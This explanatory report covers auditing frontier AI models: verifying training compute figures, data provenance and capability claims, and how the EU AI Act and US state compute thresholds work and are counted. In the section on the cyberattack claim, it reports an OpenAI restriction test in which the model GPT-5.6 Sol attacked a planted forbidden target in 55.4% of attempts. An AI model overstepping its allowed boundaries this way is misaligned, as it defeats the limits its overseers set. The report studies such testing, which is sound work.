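# Auditing frontier AI models: evidence on training compute, data provenance and systemic capability

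## What an audit of a frontier model has to establish

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. These models can draft contracts, write software and search programs for security flaws. An audit is an independent check of the developer's claims, systems and practices against evidence and a stated standard. Accountants check company finances in a similar way, as testing laboratories do food and consumer goods.

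An auditor of a frontier model has to establish how much computation went into training it, what data it was trained on, and whether it can do things that endanger the public. The developer holds most of the evidence on all three and publishes little of it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose about their main models. The average was about 41 out of 100, compared with 58 a year earlier, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the index changed its questions and its list of companies between editions. Training data and training compute were among the topics on which companies disclosed least.

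### How developers make a frontier model

A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine the strength of the connections in a neural network. A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output through many layers of arithmetic. Engineers get these numbers by training the network rather than writing them by hand.

Staff start by collecting text, images and recordings. They then remove duplicates, filter out harmful or low-quality material, and convert the rest into tokens, the small units (often a word or part of one) that the model processes. Most of the evidence about data provenance, the record of where the material came from and under what rights, comes from this stage. If nobody records a file's source then, an auditor may have great trouble reconstructing it later.

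Pre-training comes next. For a language model, the training program feeds in a stretch of tokens, has the model predict the next one, measures the error and adjusts the parameters to reduce it. It repeats this over an enormous body of text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic steps, called floating-point operations (FLOP). Processing each token takes arithmetic with the model's parameters, so the total grows roughly with the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens, and doubling both roughly quadruples it. Evidence of training compute builds up while the chips run, in job logs, hardware records and, where the developer rents its machines, the supplier's invoices.

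Pre-training produces a base model, which can continue a text but is not yet a good assistant. In post-training, the developer trains it further on worked examples, rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones. People may judge the outputs, or a program may check them where answers are clearly right or wrong, as in mathematics and code. Some developers also use distillation, in which one model trains on the outputs of another. These steps use more compute and add new data, some from paid specialists and some from other models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used, so an auditor who examined only pre-training would miss a good deal.

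Last, the developer builds the model into a product. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that joins several models, such as GPT-5, to a chat window, web access and filters. A model can also work as an agent with little human supervision if it has tools for browsing or running code, and software that lets it plan and act over many steps. Evidence about capability can only come from a model that already exists, and it goes out of date because the same parameters may achieve more next month with better tools, and developers keep updating models after release.

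### Audit, evaluation and verification

People in the field often use "verification", "evaluation" and "audit" loosely. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a paper that argues for independent audits of the leading developers, defines each separately. Verification means confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property, such as a training compute figure, is true. Evaluation covers any activity that measures, characterises or analyses the properties of AI models and systems, or of the organisations that run them. An audit is a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that its statements are accurate, that it meets applicable standards, or both.

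Suppose a developer announces that its new model failed 95% of a set of hacking tasks. A team that sets the model some hacking tasks of its own and scores the results has carried out an evaluation. This is roughly the activity that NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* describes: researchers give a system a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. A team that repeats the developer's own test under the same conditions, and gets 95% again, has verified a claim. An auditor would go on to ask whether the tasks were hard enough to mean anything, whether the developer tested the version it later released, and whether it ran other tests and kept quiet about them. Those questions call for documents and interviews as well as the model. (How much confidence the answers deserve depends on how much the auditor saw, which Brundage and colleagues grade on a four-step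 scale.)

The reference to standards matters because, if auditors only verified claims, a developer could pass by claiming almost nothing. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a company that says only that it thought about safety before deployment. The public would learn very little from an audit that checked this statement.

The difference between an auditor and an evaluator has practical consequences. In late September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a document that included, as NPR reported, a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. Since either would satisfy the pledge, a company could plausibly keep it by hiring a firm to run a narrow set of tests, without anyone checking the company's claims against its records.

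### What a bias metric measures

Many AI audits have been about bias, and a small example shows what such an audit can establish. Take a program that advises a lender on loan applications, and write 1 for "approve" and 0 for "refuse". An auditor submits ten applications from each of two groups. The program approves seven from the first group and four from the second, so its average predictions are 0.7 and 0.4, and the gap between them is 0.3. In symbols:

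gap = | E[f(x) | A = 1] − E[f(x) | A = 0] |

Here f(x) is the program's prediction for application x, A is the group, and E is the average. Statisticians call this the demographic parity gap. When the gap is zero, the program approves both groups at the same rate.

The calculation needs only the program's answers and each applicant's group, but the number of answers limits its precision. If the ten applications per group are random draws, the standard error of the gap is about 0.21, and the auditor can't rule out a true gap close to zero. With 1,000 applications per group and the same approval rates, the standard error drops to about 0.02, without the auditor looking any further inside the program.

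In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested this intuition. They trained 1,650 small classifiers (programs that sort inputs into one of two classes) with varied gaps, then trained a second network to estimate each gap from a batch of queries and responses. When the second network was reasonably large, bigger batches cut its average error by 0.04 to 0.10. Access to the classifiers' internal values cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. Their explanation is that the outputs already contain the information needed to measure a gap between average outputs. These were toy models with five input features and synthetic data, far simpler than a frontier model, but the explanation follows from the definition of the gap and doesn't depend on the model's size. It does assume that the auditor receives the model's real answers.

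The same property limits what the metric can establish. Suppose two models give identical answers to all 2,000 loan applications, so both have a gap of 0.3. One is a simple formula fitted on a laptop in a minute, and the other is a frontier model trained for months on a hundred thousand chips. An assessor with only that number can't tell which model is which, whether either developer used pirated books, or whether either model could write working malware, which the loan applications don't test.

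Bias audits are still useful, because a biased loan decision harms the applicant and testing outputs is the right way to find that harm. Brundage and colleagues include biased outputs among the unintended behaviours that a frontier audit should cover. But the size of a model's bias gap doesn't show whether the model is dangerous in other ways.

### Three claims and the evidence for them

Suppose a developer says that a new model was "trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP", was "trained only on licensed and public data", and "gives no serious help with cyberattacks". These three claims are invented, but real developers make claims of each kind.

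The compute claim is the most like an entry in a company's accounts. An auditor can estimate the total from the number of parameters and tokens, and separately from the number of chips, their speed, how long they ran and how fully they were used. If both estimates are close to 8 × 10^24 FLOP and the training logs agree, the claim is well supported. Brundage and colleagues list the records an auditor might ask for: logs of how the company allocated its compute, records of training runs, hardware configurations, and a reconciliation of declared with logged compute.

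A missing run would refute the claim. If the developer left out a post-training stage of 3 × 10^24 FLOP, the true total is 1.1 × 10^25. Some laws attach duties to models above a set total, so the omission could affect whether those duties apply. There may also be honest disagreement about what counts, such as whether to include the compute that another model used to generate training data. Until the developer states its counting rule, there is no definite claim to check. Logs can show that certain runs took place, but it is much harder to establish that there were no others, which Brundage and colleagues call the completeness problem.

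The developer and its cloud supplier, if it has one, hold nearly all of this evidence, and outsiders see little of it. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* reports OpenAI's statement that it trained Astra on more than 100,000 chips at a site in Texas. A chip count alone doesn't establish training compute, because the same chips do three times as much work in 90 days as in 30. The short section on data and training in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the release, gives no figure for compute, parameters or tokens. Developers can also disclose less over time. AI21 Labs, a smaller developer, published a total of 6.00 × 10^23 FLOP for the 2024 index, but Wan and colleagues found that it no longer did so in 2025.

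The data claim is difficult to confirm because of the word "only". An auditor would need a full inventory of what went into every stage of training, a licence or public source for each item, and some assurance that the inventory matches what the training program read. A single private document with no licence would refute the claim. The developer holds most of the evidence, but data suppliers and rightsholders have their own copies of contracts, and outsiders with access to the model can sometimes find statistical traces of a particular text.

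OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) shows roughly how much an outsider can learn from a published statement. OpenAI puts the text data at "more than 10 trillion tokens", the highest of three bands on the form, so a reader can't tell whether the total is 11 trillion or 100 trillion. It names one large public dataset, Common Crawl (an archive of web pages), and describes most other sources by category. It also reports using private datasets from third parties, users' interactions with products such as ChatGPT, synthetic data from its own earlier models, and material that it and its vendors created for training. OpenAI therefore could not make the specimen claim about Astra, and does not make it. A reader can't use the summary to check whether the training data includes a given newspaper archive or medical forum. Anthropic's Transparency Hub is briefer, describing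 the training data of Claude Sonnet 5.5 as a "proprietary mix" of public, private and synthetic sources.

Unlike the other two claims, the cyberattack claim is about what the model can do, so training records can't settle it. It is also the vaguest of the three. Someone has to decide what "serious" means and whether the claim is about the model or the product. OpenAI reports in the system card that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. That would refute the claim for the model. OpenAI also describes stronger protections against harmful use, so a weaker version of the claim might hold for the product as long as those protections work. An auditor would therefore want to test both the released version and one with most of its safeguards removed, to distinguish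 what the model can't do from what it refuses to do.

Even many failed attempts can't quite confirm that a model is unable to give serious help with an attack, though one well-documented success at a real attack would refute it. OpenAI met the same problem when it tested whether its models respect restrictions. It gave them extremely hard hacking exercises and planted an easier but forbidden target in the surrounding test equipment. At the highest reasoning setting, its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on that target in 55.4% of attempts, and Astra never did. OpenAI cautions that this zero rate does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary in real settings. In tests of ability, the testers may also not have tried hard enough. A model that produces nothing useful for an evaluator in four days might do better for a criminal with four months and better tools.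 An auditor can therefore reasonably conclude only that capable testers, with stated tools and a stated amount of time, failed to get serious help.

Evidence about capability is less concentrated in the developer's hands than the other evidence, because anyone with an account can question a released model. But the developer still controls the versions without safeguards, the internal test results and the logs of actual misuse. It also knows, or could find out, whether the test questions were in the training data. If they were, a score may reflect memory more than skill. Wan and colleagues found that none of the 13 companies adequately disclosed this overlap, so an auditor who wants to rely on a capability score also needs part of the data record.

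## Training compute thresholds and what they stand for

Training compute is the only one of the three kinds of evidence for which lawmakers have set a numerical threshold. Developers take on additional duties when a model exceeds it. Lawmakers chose compute as a proxy for how much harm a model could do, which is much harder to measure. Compute has become a less reliable proxy as developers have changed how they train models.

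### The thresholds in law

Two training compute thresholds help to classify models under the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The lower one helps to identify general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The Act has no simple test for this, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) supply one: more than 10^23 FLOP of training compute, and the ability to generate language or to generate images or video from text. The higher threshold, in Article 51 of the Act, is 10^25 FLOP. Above it, the Act presumes that a GPAI model has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and classifies it as a model with systemic risk.

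California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. President Biden used the same figure in his 2023 Executive Order 14110, which President Trump later revoked.

| Law | Training compute | Other condition | Applies from | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Commission guidelines | More than 10^23 FLOP | Generates language, or images or video from text | 2 August 2025 | Indicative sign of a GPAI model: technical documentation, copyright policy, public summary of training data |
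| EU AI Act, Article 51 | More than 10^25 FLOP | None | 2 August 2025 | Presumption of high-impact capabilities: notification, model evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity |
| EU AI Act, Commission guidelines | More than one third of the original model's compute | The company modifies someone else's GPAI model | 2 August 2025 | The modifier becomes a provider, with documentation limited to the modification; systemic-risk duties as well if the original model has systemic risk |
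| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Annual revenue above $500 million for the heaviest duties | 1 January 2026 | Transparency and incident reports; a published safety framework from large developers |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | Annual revenue above $500 million for the heaviest duties | 1 January 2027 | A published safety framework and incident reports |

Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100, an older chip for training AI models, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed. Reaching 10^23 operations would take about 530 of these chips for a week, 10^25 about 53,000, and 10^26 about 530,000. Real runs need more chips or more time, because the chips don't sustain their rated speed.

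The threshold of 10^23 FLOP is only indicative. It is roughly the compute that developers use to train a one-billion-parameter model on a large amount of data. The Commission first proposed 10^22, as the law firm Slaughter and May notes in *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, and raised the figure after a public consultation. Its original examples had included small research models from universities and non-profits, which it decided were not typical of the models that the law should cover. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP only to transcribe speech exceeds the threshold but isn't a GPAI model, because it does one narrow task. An unusually versatile model below the threshold could still be one. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* cites the research organisation Epoch AI's count of at least 201 models above 10^23 FLOP and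 another 126 that may be above it.

Under the one-third rule, a company that further trains an existing model becomes a provider under the Act only if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the original model took 6 × 10^24 FLOP, the company would have to use more than 2 × 10^24 FLOP. Without such a limit, every firm that adapted a model to its own customer letters might become a provider. A company that exceeds the limit has to document only its changes and the new training data, unless the original model counts as one with systemic risk. In that case, the company becomes the provider of a model with systemic risk, and also has to notify the Commission and evaluate the model.

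### Two weeks to notify

A provider whose model meets the 10^25 threshold must notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at the latest. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the duty arises when the model meets the threshold or when it becomes known that it will. The second case is likely to be more common. The law firm Pinsent Masons cites the explanation in the Act's recitals (its explanatory preamble) that training a GPAI model takes considerable planning, including allocating compute in advance, so a provider should know beforehand that its model will meet the threshold.

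Suppose a company commits on 1 March to a training run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP that will begin in May. It already knows that the model will exceed the threshold, so on a plain reading the notification is due by 15 March, before the model exists. The company may use the notification to argue that its model lacks high-impact capabilities despite exceeding the threshold.

The Act also obliges the European Commission to amend the threshold when technical progress requires it. The Commission has said it could change the figure or add further thresholds. Governments were asking for a change before the duties applied. Luca Bertuzzi, a journalist at the regulatory news service MLex, reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025) that France and Germany wanted a higher figure to ease the burden on local firms. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua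 Bengio also supported a revision. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists the review among the Commission's priorities for 2026.

Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April 2026 the Commission still hadn't committed to updating the threshold, although observers expected tens of models to exceed it within months. Amendments to the Act took effect in July, but according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, they did not suspend or defer the obligations for GPAI models. The 10^25 threshold appears to have remained in place through the year. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes it as "currently under review", and Uuk (2026) reported no change to it in late November in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

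### The argument for counting compute

Heim and Koessler make the fullest case for using compute in this way, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the Institute for Law and AI, makes a very similar one. Both observe that models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and that more capable models can do more harm. Developers can also calculate training compute early and cheaply, and only a few companies can afford the largest runs. A regulator who wants to find potentially dangerous models without burdening other developers therefore has good reason to start with the models that took the most compute.

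The link between compute and capability rests on scaling laws, which are regularities that researchers have found by training many models of different sizes. They relate compute to loss, a measure of the error in a model's predictions. A simple version has this form:

L = a × C^(−b)

Here L is the loss, C is training compute, and a and b are constants that researchers fit to the results. If b is 0.05, ten times as much compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, which is a cut of 11%. Cutting the loss by another 11% takes another tenfold increase in compute. This is one reason to set thresholds in powers of ten, and why an auditor learns little about a model's ability from whether its training took 2 × 10^25 or 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

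Loss falls fairly smoothly as training compute grows, but a model's capability at a particular task may jump. Early versions of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of addition, subtraction and multiplication. According to the Institute for Law and AI, performance rose well above chance at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for an answer that is nearly right. The Institute replies that for many purposes only the right answer counts. Either way, a regulator can't use a scaling law to determine how much training compute a model needs before it can write working malware.

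Heim and Koessler give two reasons for expecting harm to grow with capability. Many abilities have both good and bad uses, and a model that can find security flaws for a defender can also find them for an attacker. People also use capable models more widely and rely on them more, so a failure affects more people.

Compute thresholds have practical advantages. A developer can estimate a run's compute before it starts, when there is no model to test yet. A cloud company can confirm how much computing a customer used without learning how the model works. Since the largest runs cost millions of dollars, a high threshold spares academics and small firms. Heim and Koessler add that compute is hard to game, because a developer who cuts it to stay below the threshold will generally get a weaker, less worrying model. This assumes the training method stays the same.

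### Where compute and capability come apart

Even in ordinary pre-training, better algorithms let developers get more from each operation. The Institute for Law and AI cites estimates that these improvements are equivalent to doubling the compute budget every nine months. If that rate holds, the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance after t months is the original amount multiplied by 2^(−t/9). Thirty months passed between the adoption of the EU AI Act in June 2024 and December 2026, which makes the factor about one tenth. A developer could then use roughly 10^24 FLOP to reach the performance that took 10^25 when the Act was adopted. The nine-month figure is an average with considerable uncertainty, but at a slower rate the same reduction would only take longer.

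Reasoning training poses a different problem for compute thresholds, because it may improve a model substantially with little extra compute. In this form of post-training, the developer rewards a model for solving problems through long chains of intermediate steps. In a 2025 article written with contributors from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, Epoch AI compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model that was probably built on it. The score rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and from 50% to 95% on the hardest level of a mathematics test. Epoch AI's best guess was that the extra training took less than 10% of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o, and that the same amount of further pre-training would have changed almost nothing. OpenAI hasn't confirmed the figures, and o1 also generates more reasoning steps before it answers, so the extra training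 doesn't account for the whole gain.

DeepSeek's R1-Zero gives a cleaner comparison because it follows one model through its training. Its score on the problems of a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 10% at the start of reinforcement learning (training by reward) to 71% after 8,000 steps. Epoch AI estimates that this stage used about one fifth of the compute of the base model's pre-training. DeepSeek trained both stages itself, but if another company had done the second one, it would have stayed below the EU's one-third threshold and wouldn't have become a provider under that criterion. The one-third rule works well for a firm that adjusts a model's tone, but it is less convincing for a firm that greatly improves a model's mathematical ability.

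The 10^25 FLOP threshold could miss capability gains from reasoning training because it counts every operation equally, even though some operations add more capability than others. For example, a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training and reasoning training worth another 10% of that would total 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP. It would fall below the threshold, although it may be far more capable than a model with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP of pre-training alone.

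Heim and Koessler recognised that post-training could improve a model as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute, but they still recommended counting only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning used so little compute. It usually took about 1% of the pre-training total, and at most about 14% in the large cases they knew of. That reason has weakened, because Epoch AI found that compute for reasoning training was growing roughly tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute was growing by a factor of four to five a year. A stage that starts at 10% of the pre-training total needs only one tenfold increase to equal it. Their other main reason still holds: the established scaling laws describe pre-training, not the sum of all stages. A regulator who adds all the stages together therefore gets a more complete total, but it is less clear what that total indicates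 about the model.

GPT-5 is probably the best-known case of a more capable model that took less compute to train. Another 2025 article from Epoch AI, *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, estimated that OpenAI had departed from its pattern of using more compute for each new generation. Ranking the two models by training compute would therefore probably put them in the wrong order of capability. GPT-4.5 had a very large pre-training run, but for GPT-5, OpenAI seems to have found that it could gain more by applying heavy post-training to a smaller base model. In principle, it could have expanded the post-training until the total exceeded that of GPT-4.5, but gathering the data and running the experiments would have taken longer than the company was willing to wait in a competitive market. OpenAI has published no total for either model, so this account is inferred from outside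 the company. Epoch AI also expected the decline to be temporary, with later models using more compute again as OpenAI's supply of chips grew.

### Compute spent on other models, and after training

A model can benefit from compute used to train another model. In distillation, a small "student" model learns from a large "teacher", often by copying the scores that the teacher gives to each possible next token. DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the compute. Those models were small by today's standards, and the ratio may not hold for larger ones. If it did, a teacher trained with 10^26 FLOP could produce a nearly equal student for 3 × 10^24, which is below the EU's systemic-risk threshold and far below the American ones. Epoch AI notes that policies typically count only the student's training run. Meta trained its smaller Llama 4 models partly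 by distillation from a larger one called Behemoth.

Synthetic data works in a similar way, except that the new model trains on text another model wrote. For phi-4, a small Microsoft model, generating this text took compute equal to about 25% of the pre-training budget, which Epoch AI regards as an unusually high share. The EU counts this compute towards the total, while the Biden order did not. Developers also train separate reward models to score answers during reinforcement learning, and the quality of these scores affects what the main model learns. Two developers who do the same work could report different totals if they follow different counting rules.

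No rule for counting training compute can capture what a finished model gains from better tools or more computing time per answer. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, gives a Claude model access to outside tools and databases, and the combination is much better at programming than the model alone. A developer could therefore notify the Commission of the correct training total and later release a considerably more capable product without any change to that total.

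Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, made an earlier version of this objection in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that a fixed threshold may soon be obsolete because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and small models often outperform much larger ones. Heim and Koessler replied that she had identified some real problems but had neglected the purpose of thresholds and misdescribed the existing rules. Events have mostly supported Hooker on obsolescence. The Commission was reviewing its threshold within about a year of the Act's adoption, and much of the later evidence from Epoch AI concerns methods that were barely in use when she wrote.

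### Harm, cost and the number of developers caught

The evidence for the other parts of the argument is mixed. Many kinds of harm require a capable model, but a more capable model isn't necessarily more harmful. Heim and Koessler accept that some high-compute models pose little danger and that some low-compute models, such as specialised ones that other laws would have to cover, may pose a lot. The risk also depends on how a model behaves. In OpenAI's tests of whether its models respect restrictions, Astra did better than its less capable predecessor.

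Developers can still measure training compute easily, but it is harder for a regulator to check the figure. Cloud companies could confirm it, but they may not have been asked to. Uuk describes an open letter of November 2026 in which civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers complained that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify such claims, including those about compute.

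The claim that a compute threshold covers few developers gets weaker each year the threshold stays fixed. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, a developer whose largest run was 10^24 FLOP would reach 1.6 × 10^25 two years later. As computing gets cheaper, less wealthy developers can also reach the threshold. The American states limit this effect with their revenue condition, although revenue indicates who can afford the paperwork and has little to do with how dangerous a model is.

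Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on which models it is meant to identify. The EU defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and a threshold meant to identify those models has to rise as they are trained with more compute. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon remains dangerous after others surpass it, so a threshold meant to identify every such model has to fall as better algorithms reduce the compute needed to train one.

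### When a filter is enough

Defenders of compute thresholds have a good answer to much of this criticism. Heim and Koessler and the Institute for Law and AI both describe a threshold as an initial filter, not a measure of danger. It selects models for evaluations, which then show which safeguards each model needs. The filter can be imprecise as long as the evaluations are accurate. Epoch AI criticizes thresholds but accepts that compute may still be useful as an initial filter.

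The answer works well for models that the threshold catches by mistake. If a harmless model crosses 10^25 FLOP, the provider has to notify the Commission and argue that the model is harmless, which costs money but does no lasting damage. The cost isn't trivial, since the EU threshold also triggers duties to evaluate the model, mitigate risks and maintain cybersecurity. The answer also works for the largest training runs, which are still a likely source of new abilities, because a regulator can know about them months before there is a finished model to test. Better measures of risk, such as capability evaluations or the number of users, come too late to give that warning.

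When a compute threshold serves as a first filter, the second step can correct false alarms, but it can't catch a dangerous model below the threshold because that model never reaches the second step. The mistake may also go unnoticed. The developer of a distilled model at 3 × 10^24 FLOP has no duty under the compute rule to notify the Commission or run the evaluations that would show what the model can do. The Commission may designate such a model based on its capabilities, but it must first learn about them.

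How often this will happen is uncertain. If distillation and reasoning training mainly help companies that already run the largest models, most of the dangerous small models will come from developers whom regulators are already watching. If these methods help all developers, the gap is more serious, and it is safer to assume they will because they are spreading steadily. Heim and Koessler suggest combining compute with capability evaluations or user numbers as compute becomes a weaker proxy. Epoch AI raises the possibility of regulating whole organisations, which would avoid some of the arguments about what to count.

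An auditor can act on the problem without waiting for the law to change. A developer's records should show which teacher models, synthetic data and reward models went into a release, and how much reasoning training it had. If a model with modest training compute learned from one far above the threshold, the auditor has good reason to test it as thoroughly as its teacher.

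## Estimating and checking a training compute figure

Checking a training compute figure requires knowing which computation the developer was supposed to include. There is no standard method, as industry lobbyists noted in *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a 2025 response to the European Commission's draft. The published rules agree on ordinary pre-training but differ on synthetic data, distillation and merged models. For some models, the choice of rule determines whether the total exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

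### What the developer has to include

The European Commission set out the most detailed rules in the annex to its July 2025 guidelines. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. A provider must generally count all computation that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. This includes pre-training, fine-tuning and generating private synthetic data. Computation for discarded data also counts, so a provider that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 has to include the computation for all 100. A provider that builds a model by combining or reusing other models' weights also counts the computation used to train them.

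The Commission also lets a provider leave out the training of a teacher model or reward model, and any computation for safety tests. Research from which only people learned is exempt, such as a failed experiment that taught the staff what to avoid. So is recomputation, in which chips save memory by repeating some arithmetic instead of storing the result. The provider also doesn't have to count the computation used to generate synthetic data that anyone can access, because a developer may be unable to distinguish such data from other public text.

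These rules apply when a provider is working out whether its model has systemic risk. For other models, including those near the 10^23 threshold, the Commission counts only the computation that directly contributes to updating the parameters. A developer could therefore correctly give two different totals for the same model.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI companies, published its own counting rules in its *Issue Brief*. Like the Commission, the Forum excludes recomputation and discarded versions of a model, and counts every operation equally whatever its numerical precision. It gives no rule for counting synthetic data, teacher models or post-training, but it proposes that a developer with many post-trained variants of one base model should report only the best of them in a period such as six months.

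A third set of rules comes from Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), who wrote *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* as outside experts for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. They count a computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters, or if it creates training material that depends on the model's current state. They leave out the compute used to generate synthetic text that could train any model, just as they would leave out the work of writing an ordinary book. They include the compute a teacher model uses to score tokens for a particular student model.

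| Computation | European Commission | Frontier Model Forum | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training that updates the model | Included | No separate rule | Included |
| Generating private synthetic data | Included, with discarded samples | No rule | Excluded if other models could reuse the data |
| Training a teacher model | Excluded | No rule | Excluded |
| Running the teacher to score the student's tokens | Probably included under the general rule | No rule | Included |
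| Training a reward model | Excluded | No rule | Usually excluded |
| Discarded runs | Excluded if only people learned from them | Excluded | Excluded |
| Separately trained models merged into one | Included | Included if the parts then train together | Shared base model once, plus the separate training of each |

The lobbying paper *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act* asked the Commission to drop synthetic data from the total. It argued that a whole synthetic dataset rarely ends up in the final training mix, and that isolating the compute used to generate the portion that does is technically infeasible. Erben and colleagues also object that the rule is unfair, because a company that generates its own data would report more compute than one that buys the same data. The Commission kept the rule for private data. It counts discarded samples too, so developers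 don't have to trace which samples were kept. A developer that has generated trillions of tokens on its own chips should have job records it can use to estimate the compute. The feasibility objection is stronger for old datasets that staff assembled from many sources.

The rules on merging can differ even more. Suppose a developer builds a larger model from ten existing ones, each trained separately with 2 × 10^24 FLOP. Under the Commission's rule, the larger model would start with a total of 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would count only the compute of the largest part, 2 × 10^24 FLOP, because combining models doesn't usually add their capabilities together. They accept that a developer could exploit this by hiding compute in the smaller parts, but knew of no evidence that any had.

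### A distilled model under different rules

Suppose a hypothetical teacher model has 400 billion parameters and was trained on 40 trillion tokens, while its student has 30 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion. Running one token through a standard language model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Learning from the token takes about four more per parameter, to calculate how each parameter should change, which brings the total to about six. The student's own training therefore takes 6 × 3 × 10^10 × 1.5 × 10^13, or 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP. By the same arithmetic, the teacher's took 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

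In one version of the process, the teacher scores every token the student trains on. This takes 2 × 4 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13, or 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than four times as much as training the student. In another version, the teacher writes 10 trillion tokens of new text, and the developer keeps the best 1 trillion as part of the student's training data.

| What the developer includes | Total (FLOP) | Above 10^25? |
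|---|---|---|
| Student's training only | 2.7 × 10^24 | No |
| Student's training and the teacher's scoring | 1.5 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Student's training and the synthetic text it kept | 3.5 × 10^24 | No |
| Student's training and all the synthetic text | 1.1 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Student's training and the teacher's training | 9.9 × 10^25 | Yes |

The student can exceed the threshold even if the developer counts none of the teacher's training. Whether it does depends on details that a user of the finished model would never notice, such as the share of tokens the teacher scored. If the teacher scored only a tenth of them, the total would be 3.9 × 10^24, well below the threshold.

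On a literal reading of the European Commission's exemption, a developer that put all 10 trillion tokens of its synthetic text on a public website could leave out the compute used to generate them. The total would fall from 1.1 × 10^25 to 2.7 × 10^24 for the same model. The exemption makes sense for a company that finds the text online and can't tell where it came from, but it is hard to justify for the company that generated the text and has the records.

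None of the three sets of rules includes the compute used to train the teacher. Leaving it out is reasonable, since a developer with ten students would otherwise count the same run ten times, but the student may benefit greatly from that training. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) gives an estimate that a distilled model can be up to about ten times smaller than its teacher, and concludes that a developer might need roughly ten times less compute to reach comparable capabilities. The paper uses the term "adjusted compute" for the compute a model would have needed to reach the same performance from scratch. At the full tenfold ratio, the student's adjusted compute would be 2.7 × 10^25. An auditor can't read this figure from any log because it is for a hypothetical training run.

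### Two ways to estimate the total

Once the developer knows what to include, it can estimate the total from its hardware or from the design of the model. The hardware method uses this formula:

C = N × L × H × U

C is the training compute, N the number of chips, L the number of seconds they ran, H the peak speed of one chip in operations per second, and U the fraction of that peak speed the chips achieved. U is usually between 20% and 60% for language models, according to Erben and colleagues, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for another calculation to finish.

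H and U are easy to get wrong. A chip's peak speed depends on how many bits it uses to store each number, and halving the bits typically doubles the speed. A developer that trains with 8-bit numbers but enters the chip's 16-bit speed will report about half the true total. Some measures of U count every operation the chips perform, including recomputation. If the chips repeat the whole first pass through the model, they perform eight operations per parameter for each token instead of six, and the estimate is a third too high. Erben and colleagues avoid this by measuring utilisation from the number of tokens the system processes per second.

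The architecture method needs no information about chips:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, and the 6 is the sum of the two and four operations in the distillation example. D counts a token each time the model trains on it. In one of the European Commission's worked examples, a model with 2.6 billion parameters trains on 61 billion tokens 164 times, which makes D about 10 trillion and the total 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Using the size of the dataset for D instead would give less than 10^21 FLOP.

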